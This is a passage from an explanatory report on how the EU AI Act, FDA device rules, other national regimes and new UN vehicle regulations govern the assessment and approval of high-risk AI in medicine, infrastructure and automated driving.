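Section A of Annex I now contains eleven laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in the products these laws cover. Section B covers cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. AI in these products can still be "high-risk", but almost none of the Act's duties apply to it directly.

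Authorities in these sectors were already approving designs before sale, and the EU did not want to add a second approval system. The Act therefore requires the European Commission to take the high-risk AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector laws. For aviation, the Commission must do this "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms", according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

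This avoids duplication, but the duty to take requirements into account is weak because it has no deadline and the Commission could consider a requirement and adopt only part of it. A driverless taxi could therefore operate in Europe for years under vehicle rules that cover less than the AI Act, or more, depending on what the Commission writes.

The amendment moved machinery, such as industrial robots, from Section A to Section B on stricter terms. The Commission must update the machinery law with health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for Section A products start. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

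### What must the provider assess and test?

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. It has four parts:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. It estimates and evaluates those risks, including the ones that would arise from foreseeable misuse.
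3. It evaluates further risks that appear in data from the system's actual use.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks.

The Act does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use FMEA, STPA or another method for the first part. The provider must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot remove, it must add controls where appropriate and give users information and, where needed, training. A warning in the manual that the scan reader is unreliable for patients who have had brain surgery would not be enough if the provider could have fixed the weakness with better training data.

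The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define the term. As with the car industry's "absence of unreasonable risk", somebody has to choose a test, such as a comparison with human performance or a limit on the rate of harm.

The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider itself has chosen in advance. Suppose the maker of the scan reader wants to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of epidural bleeds, the type that commercial products most often missed. The system would have to detect every bleed in a test of about 60 such cases. If the maker set the limit at 20%, 14 cases would be enough. Either threshold would satisfy the duty to set one in advance. But the Act also requires the threshold to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so an outside reviewer, if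 there is one, would have grounds to reject the 20% limit.

Under other articles, the provider must also show that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places where the system will be used. A provider that plans to sell a scan reader across Europe, for example, would find it hard to defend a test set from a single hospital with young patients. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must cope adequately with errors and attacks.

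Providers may also test high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale. The 2024 Act allowed this only for uses in Annex III, and the amendment extended it to Section A products such as medical devices. The main conditions include an approved plan, the informed consent of the people involved and a six-month limit, which the provider can extend once. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A silent trial meets this condition easily because nobody acts on the output.

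Each country may now decide whether to allow such tests for cars, trains and other Section B products, under a framework that it must first send to the Commission. The amendment copies most of the conditions but leaves out the one about reversing decisions. This omission is understandable because a collision cannot be reversed, but it makes public safety depend more on the testing plan and on supervision during the test.

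### Who carries out the conformity assessment?

The provider of the grid adviser carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that the design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. No outsider has to review this before release, although the authorities can demand the documents later. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

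Providers of infrastructure AI also register it only at national level, not in the public part of the EU's database. That protects information that attackers could use, but it will make it hard for researchers and journalists to learn which systems exist or how well they were assessed. National authorities will also supervise these systems. The amendment made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for many products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but not for critical infrastructure or products under Annex I.

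A notified body has to assess the scan reader. This is an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products, and the manufacturer pays it. It would check compliance with the AI Act during the review that device law already requires, so the manufacturer would go through one procedure instead of two. The notified body can examine the training and test data where necessary, and ask for more tests or run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model if nothing else will settle a doubt. The amendment added an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system under the AI Act.

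Not every notified body will be able to assess every product. The amendment introduced codes for the kinds of AI that a body is competent to assess. The scan reader's manufacturer would need a body with code AIP 0111, for medical devices, and probably AIH 0204, for AI that processes images and video. Another code covers "emerging" technologies, including AI agents.

There may be too few such bodies at first. Those already designated under product law can assess AI under a transitional arrangement if an earlier review covered certain requirements, such as their independence and expertise. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the transitional power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. Manufacturers could face a queue if too few bodies are fully designated by August 2028.

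Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer can use this option for a product that contains high-risk AI only if it also applies harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### When does a change require a new assessment?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

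Suppose the scan reader's maker plans to retrain it every six months on new scans. The new versions do not need another assessment if the first one covers the retraining procedure, the tests each new version has to pass and the limits on what may change. If the maker later offers the software for children, it will need a new assessment, because the first one covered only adults.

This is more flexible than the statistical rule that every update resets the count to zero. It is a practical compromise, since no notified body could repeat a full assessment every few weeks. Its success depends on how well the planned tests detect new faults. A plan like this would have caught the fault in Waymo's 2025 update only if its tests had included a stopped school bus.

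A hospital that substantially modifies the scan reader, for instance by retraining it on its own scans outside the planned limits, becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Under the amendment, the original company must then supply documentation and technical access and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose model could use this exemption, and a hospital that ignored the restriction would then have to assess the model without the company's help.

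The Act will not apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that this depends on the type and model, so if the maker lawfully sells one copy of the scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

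This spares manufacturers from reassessing old products, but it gives them a reason to release early and then leave the design unchanged. A company might put off a safety improvement because it would trigger the full set of duties. The problem should be smaller for AI than for lifts, because developers update most software often and few will be able to sell the same version for long.

### Who must assess the effects on people's rights?

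Article 27 also requires the organisation using the system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about individuals. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The amendment lets them refer to a data protection assessment that already covers some of this.

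The duty applies only to uses in Annex III, and it explicitly excludes critical infrastructure. The grid adviser and the driverless taxi are therefore exempt. So is the scan reader, unless it also counts as a triage system for emergency patients, in which case a public hospital would have to assess it. For most AI in the three sectors, users don't have to make this kind of assessment. That leaves a gap, because a hospital knows things the provider does not, such as how busy its night shift is.

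### Why did the EU postpone the duties?

The main reason was a lack of standards. The AI Act's requirements are broad, and providers are supposed to rely for the details on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

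The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and had published only one by October 2026. Several countries were also late in appointing the authorities that will enforce the Act and designate notified bodies. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Type of system | Original start | New start | Delay |
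|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are not ready. A provider can comply without the standards, but it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or an "appropriate" level of accuracy means and persuade the authorities that it is right. This is harder for small companies. It also makes assessments less consistent, since two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same scan reader.

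Standards will not remove all of this uncertainty. One standard has to cover many products, and a threshold that suits one product, such as a limit of 5% missed bleeds, can be meaningless for another, such as a lift door. A standard is therefore more likely to describe how to choose a threshold than to set one.

### Should medical devices leave the Act's direct requirements?

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of EU medical device law in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). According to Medical Device Network, the reform would remove medical devices from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Device law would become the main framework, and lawmakers would have to include in it any AI requirements they wanted to keep.

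MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says that adding the AI Act's duties makes compliance more complex, costs money and delays useful products without making them safer. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe also defends a similar plan that the European Parliament had supported during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, arguing that the plan did not delete or weaken the requirements for medical devices.

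Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* objected to that plan because it would have moved medical devices to Section B, leaving AI in these devices with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful duties. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from the German testing organisations' association TÜV-Verband, made a similar complaint about the device reform in September, warning of a "sector exit" from the AI Act.

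Both industry groups have money at stake, since manufacturers would save on compliance and testing organisations earn fees from independent assessments. The merits of their arguments depend largely on what device law alone requires of AI. It already requires risk management and clinical evidence, so the manufacturers are right that it overlaps with the AI Act. But it has no detailed rules on training data. Without the AI Act, a notified body would have less specific grounds for rejecting a scan reader trained on too few elderly patients. The Danish hospital's false alarms from age-related calcium deposits suggest that this is a real weakness.

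The 2026 amendment left medical devices in Section A, but it requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit for manufacturers because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit a requirement only if the overall level of protection stays the same. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of duties.

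The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) predicted that the dispute would move to the device reform, and it did. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee approved a version of the reform that largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. On 8 December the national governments agreed on their own position, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticised for lowering the safety requirements for AI. Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate a final text, so medical devices remain in Section A for now.

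A compromise could follow the terms for machinery. If the reform required the Commission to write equivalent AI rules into device law by August 2028, manufacturers would have a single law to follow and patients would lose little protection. A move to Section B without such a deadline would justify the critics' concern, because the AI Act's duties would stop applying at once and their replacements might take years.

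### What do other countries require?

South Korea has the closest equivalent to the AI Act. The other three rules in the table require an assessment in a narrower set of cases, and two of them apply only to government bodies.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI that could significantly affect life, safety or rights in listed fields, including healthcare, transport, energy and drinking water | A check on whether the system is "high-impact", then risk management, human supervision and records | Law since 22 January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won |
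| US memo M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI output as a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety | Testing and an impact assessment before use, then monitoring | Binding on agencies, which can waive it |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department uses software to make or support administrative decisions about people | A questionnaire that produces an impact score | Binding on departments |
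| Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024 | AI is a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or healthcare | An impact assessment focused on discrimination | State law, enforced by the attorney general |

All three example systems could be high-impact under the **Korean** law. Companies must decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, though they can ask the science ministry to confirm. The law does not require an independent assessment, and companies need only make an effort to assess a system's effects on people's rights. The maximum fine is roughly $20,000, compared with €15 million in the EU, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, the law will influence companies mainly through its paperwork and the ministry's power to order corrections.

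**Memo M-25-21**, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 3 April 2025, gave American federal agencies a year to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. Uses presumed to be high-impact include medical diagnosis and safety-critical functions of infrastructure. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would therefore have to test the scan reader before using it, and a federal power agency would have to do the same with the grid adviser. If the supplier won't reveal the model or its data, the agency can test the model by giving it inputs and checking the results.

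The memo does not apply to private hospitals, utilities or robotaxi companies. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. But the memo makes the organisation that will use the system responsible for testing it, which the EU's Article 27 mostly does not do in these sectors.

In **Canada**, a government department answers questions about a planned system, such as how serious and how reversible its decisions are. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including expert review and a human who makes the final decision. If the department scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, the system's impact score falls by 15%. For example, a score of 58% would fall to about 49%, moving the system from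 level III to level II.

The questionnaire costs little to complete, and departments have to publish the results. But it records what officials plan and believe, and does not measure how often the system is wrong. It is also meant for decisions such as who receives a benefit or a visa, so it would not normally cover any of the three example systems. A federal bill that would have regulated companies' high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

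**Colorado's** law was the first broad state law on high-risk AI in the United States. Under the 2024 text, organisations that use high-risk AI must assess it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment focuses mainly on unlawful discrimination, so it could miss an AI system that reads medical scans and is equally dangerous for all patients. The text also largely exempts systems that a federal agency such as the FDA has cleared. In 2025 legislators postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite the law. Companies should check for later changes before relying on the 2024 text.

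Neither the federal memo nor Colorado's law as written in 2024 would require a private American company to show that its driverless taxi, or its AI system that advises grid operators, is physically safe. Any such requirement has to come from the rules for roads or electricity.

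## When must medical AI be reviewed before it is sold?

American law requires private companies to have many medical products reviewed before sale. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The scan reader is a device because it looks for signs of a disease. The same language model could be a device in one product and an ordinary program in another. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them, including programs for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records, and some decision support for doctors.

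### Which route does a product take?

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II. There are three main routes to market:

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale | The product is "substantially equivalent" to the older one in intended use, technology and performance |
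| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any special ones for that kind of device, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

More than 96% of AI devices go through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association figure that 24x7 reports. It is usually the cheapest route, because the maker can often rely on tests with stored data and rarely needs a trial. A new AI device can be equivalent to an older one that doesn't use AI, if the two have the same intended use and, among other conditions, the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

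A De Novo authorisation makes the 510(k) route available to later products. In 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorise ContaCT, Viz.ai's software that alerts specialists to possible strokes. Makers of other triage software could then claim equivalence to it.

Small losses in sensitivity can add up under this system. Suppose reviewers accept any product whose sensitivity is within two percentage points of its predecessor's, because the tests cannot detect smaller differences. If the first product catches 94% of bleeds and each new one is compared only with the last, the fifth successor could catch as few as 84%. The FDA can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum sensitivity for that kind of product.

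The hospital association complains that 510(k) limits how many uses a maker can seek clearance for at once. This is an obstacle for software that can look for dozens of conditions, though each condition needs its own evidence.

### Which decision support is exempt?

Software that advises doctors is exempt if it meets four legal conditions, which McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* sets out:

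1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a laboratory test or a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The scan reader fails the first condition, and a chatbot for patients fails the third. A program that suggests drug doses from a patient's records and shows the doctor the guideline it used could meet all four.

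On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition. Its 2022 guidance had allowed exempt software to offer a list of treatments but not a single recommendation, and had ruled out risk scores. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It also gives a risk score as an example of software it would not enforce them against. The law has not changed, so later FDA leadership could reverse this.

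The agency widened the exemption for wellness products on the same day. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose now needs no review if, among other conditions, it is non-invasive, is sold only for wellness and does not guide treatment.

There are good arguments for the change. The old rule encouraged makers to add worse options to a good recommendation just to turn it into a list. Reviews also cost money and delay useful products, and the doctor still makes the decision.

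But a doctor can't always check the software's answer. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has an 18% risk of a heart attack within ten years. The doctor can see the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, but can't tell from them whether the figure should have been 8%. Only a study of many patients could show that. So the new policy is easier to defend for recommendations that a doctor can compare with a guideline than for risk scores.

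Without an FDA review, hospitals have to do more of the testing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres already scrutinise AI tools closely. Smaller hospitals may not have the staff to do this. Owens considers general-purpose chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health, and the FDA does not currently oversee them.

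### What does the FDA ask for in an application?

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what makers should submit. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Even final FDA guidance normally contains recommendations rather than requirements.

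| Topic | What the maker should provide | Example for the scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An analysis of hazards over the product's whole life, including missing or confusing information | A radiologist assumes that an unflagged scan is clear |
| Data | Where the data came from, how experts labelled them and how well they represent the intended patients | Scans from several hospitals, with no patient in both the training and test sets |
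| Validation | Performance on independent data, with the statistical uncertainty and results for subgroups | Sensitivity for epidural bleeds and for elderly patients |
| Usability | Evidence that users can find and understand the information they need | Radiologists work through sample cases on the real screen |

The draft also contains a sample "model card", a short public summary of a product. Hospitals would benefit from these, since the FDA's public documents often leave out results for subgroups.

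RAPS reports that two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, want the agency to adapt its advice to different kinds of device. They complain that the draft concentrates on complex AI and neglects simpler systems.

### How can a maker agree updates in advance?

The FDA normally expects a new application when a maker significantly changes a device. Since 2022, the law has allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without applying again, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

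Suppose the scan reader's maker wants to retrain it for a new brand of CT scanner. The plan might contain these terms:

- The maker may retrain the model on scans from the new machine, but the software must still flag only bleeds, and only in adults.
- Before release, each new version must catch at least 276 of 300 bleeds (92%) in scans that played no part in its training, and stay below a set rate of false alarms.
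- The maker must tell hospitals what has changed and be able to restore the old version.

A retrained version that really catches only 89% of bleeds would pass the 300-bleed test about 5% of the time. If the maker tested three such versions, each on fresh scans, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one would pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or set a harder test after a failure.

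A version that also looked for blocked arteries would need a new application, because it would have a different intended use.

### How might the FDA assess generative AI?

Change control plans work best for updates that the maker can predict and control. A product built on another company's language model may change whenever that company updates the model, and its users can type anything.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of them generative. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, reports that UpDoc got clearance in December 2025 for a product with a language model. Innolitics, which helps companies apply to the FDA, describes the product as a conversational system that follows a fixed protocol underneath. The spokesperson and Innolitics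 may be using different definitions of a generative device.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency has not said whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The first idea is a grid for rating risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, in four levels: it gives information, directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is how serious the consequences of an error would be. Innolitics and MedTech Dive give some of the paper's examples:

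| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs someone to act | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A directive answer would still be directive if it included "talk to your doctor". Assessors would also have to consider whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do.

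*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But a program's independence is only a rough guide to the probability of harm. Suppose one program acts alone and makes one mistake per 1,000 patients. Another only advises doctors and makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 patients, of which the doctors catch 15. If the mistakes were equally serious, the grid would rate the second program as less risky, even though it harms five times as many patients. Assessors would therefore still need to measure error rates.

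The FDA's discussion paper also does not specify which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Could software take an exam like a doctor's?

The second idea is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that generative AI has too many possible inputs and outputs to test exhaustively, just as nobody tests a doctor on every possible case. The FDA would assess the finished product rather than the language model inside it.

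The product would first be tested on benchmarks in up to ten areas, depending on its use. These include recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, calculating doses and answering consistently when a question is reworded. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. The options range from tests on stored patient data, through silent trials and tests with actors playing patients, to a prospective study, which not every product would need.

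The comparison with doctors has limits because a language model may fail at something easy after passing a harder test, whereas an examiner can assume that someone who diagnoses a rare disease can also read a chart. GPT-5 answered image questions correctly without the images, which shows how misleading an exam score can be. The tests with reworded questions and long conversations would catch some of these failures.

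The test also needs a pass mark. The FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Suppose 100 patients describe symptoms that need urgent care. The panel would send all 100 to hospital, a median doctor 95, and the chatbot 96. The chatbot would pass if compared with the median doctor but fail if compared with the panel. The test would also need to include patients who can safely stay at home, because otherwise a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score.

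### Can monitoring replace some of the testing?

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for this trade in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

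How well monitoring after release can replace testing beforehand depends on how quickly it would find a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations before release would have about a 74% chance of missing the problem. At 100,000 conversations a day, the chatbot would give about ten dangerous answers a day. If doctors reviewed 1,000 random conversations a month, they would find a dangerous answer about once every ten months, and by then about 3,000 would have reached patients. Random checks are therefore a poor substitute for testing, unless the maker starts with few users or has doctors focus on the riskiest conversations.

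The agency is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

A company that builds a medical device on another developer's AI model may not know how the model was trained or when it will change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which the developer voluntarily gives the FDA a file of confidential information about the model. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. However, a developer that sells mostly to other industries would have little reason to take part.

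### What did the comments disagree about?

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for the software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate the software. The discussion paper also gives makers the main responsibility for monitoring. But a maker may never learn what happened to a patient unless the hospital reports it, so hospitals can't leave all the monitoring to the maker.

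People also disagree about how the agency should use the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using it to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not to determine the product's legal class or route to market (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks.

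The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. The Chamber is right that information for a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a drug dose today. But patients usually can't judge medical advice as well as a doctor can, so the FDA has good reason to ask for more evidence when no professional will see the advice before a patient acts on it.

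The federation also dislikes the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would rather test the specific tasks a product is meant to do. The FDA's proposal already ties the tests to the intended use, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The practical danger is that a maker could advertise a pass on a few tasks as proof of broad medical skill.

Respondents to earlier consultations were similarly split over new rules. In January 2025, AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a separate consultation on performance after sale, patients asked for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

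### How do the EU and Britain differ?

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so a notified body must assess it. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. These rules apply separately from the AI Act.

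A program that recommends a single drug dose to a doctor could go on sale in the United States without review but need review by a notified body in the EU. The European rule protects patients better from unreviewed software, but it delays simple tools that a doctor could easily check. The reform of device law now under negotiation could change this balance.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its rules date from 2002 and derive from older EU law. They put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, so its makers can declare for themselves that it complies. The British government said in 2022 that it intended to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so a product may already have passed a European review.

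In 2024 the MHRA started the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, health service staff and regulators test selected products together. One of the first was software from Philips that uses generative AI to help write radiology reports. The aim is to find out where the current rules don't suit AI and what evidence would be convincing. The MHRA and the FDA are still working on these questions for generative AI, and their officials discussed them at a conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Companies in the Airlock must still meet the ordinary rules before they sell their products, because taking part does not count as approval.

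## What must be shown before automated vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships are approved?

Both the EU and the United States require an outside review of the scan reader before it is sold. The EU also requires one for a driverless taxi, but US federal law does not, because the two regulate cars differently.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts type approval in EU countries with self-certification in the United States. Under type approval, a government authority tests and approves a design, or "type", before the maker can sell cars built to it. Under self-certification, makers declare that their own cars comply with the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the American regulator, tests some models after they go on sale and can order recalls.

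Self-certification covers only compliance with the federal standards, which deal with matters such as brakes, lights and airbags, not with whether software can drive. A robotaxi company can therefore add its own software to an ordinary, compliant car without giving the federal government any evidence of how well the software drives. Under type approval, by contrast, the authority can refuse the design until the evidence satisfies it.

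### What do the new UN rules require?

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for two instruments on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that a wider group of countries, including the United States, can adapt to their own systems. Both cover vehicles that do all the driving within a stated operating domain. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some of these vehicles need a person ready to take over and others do not. Driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control stays under separate rules.

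The two instruments share most of their technical content. The table follows Sidley's account of the draft, but the taxi examples are invented. The last amendments before the vote were mostly editorial, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

| Duty | What the maker must do | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
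| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to retirement, with internal and external audits | A named manager can stop the service after a serious incident |
| Operating domain | State the area, roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic | Mapped streets in one city, up to 40 mph, no snow |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains | The taxi stays out of closed lanes |
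| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test tools are credible | Simulated braking on wet roads matches track results |
| Data storage | Record safety-related data in a standard format | The recorder stores what the taxi detected before it braked |
| Monitoring | Investigate and report safety-related events after release | The company reports that a taxi entered a closed lane |

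The maker does most of the testing. The authority reviews the results and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, or run its own confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that would let assessors choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain, and run them in simulation if the simulator was suitable. For example, if all the lane closures in the maker's simulations had barriers, an assessor could choose one marked only with cones.

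An assessor who only repeats the maker's scenarios may catch a wrong measurement but won't discover that a type of scenario is missing. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed describing confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the maker's tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the proposal, assessors reviewing the maker's evidence could ask for extra scenarios, but the maker would supply the results. A scenario the maker had left out, such as one involving cones, would be tested only if an assessor thought of it.

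SAE also proposed requiring makers to find the root cause of crashes during testing. If the driving system had contributed, the maker would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

### What does "unreasonable risk" mean?

The instruments set general requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", rather than a maximum rate of crashes or injuries. The manufacturer must then argue that no unreasonable risk remains, which is how the car industry usually defines safety.

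The draft guidance may not settle what counts as an unreasonable risk either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises another SAE proposal, under which a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity present an unreasonable risk within the operating domain. This definition correctly considers frequency and severity, but it is circular and doesn't specify how frequent or severe a problem must be for the risk to be unreasonable.

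A second, more concrete requirement is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes guidance proposed by Britain that would have makers explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. They could compare the car with a model of a driver or describe how a good driver behaves, and could allow for national differences.

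The choice of model driver can determine whether a crash counts against the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 30 mph. A model driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 26 metres, so a careful human would have avoided the collision. If the model driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, stopping takes about 33 metres, so the taxi could hit the pedestrian and still match the model. An assessor should ask where the reaction time came from before looking at the results.

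### Which countries are bound, and from when?

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with the formal notice for this regulation.

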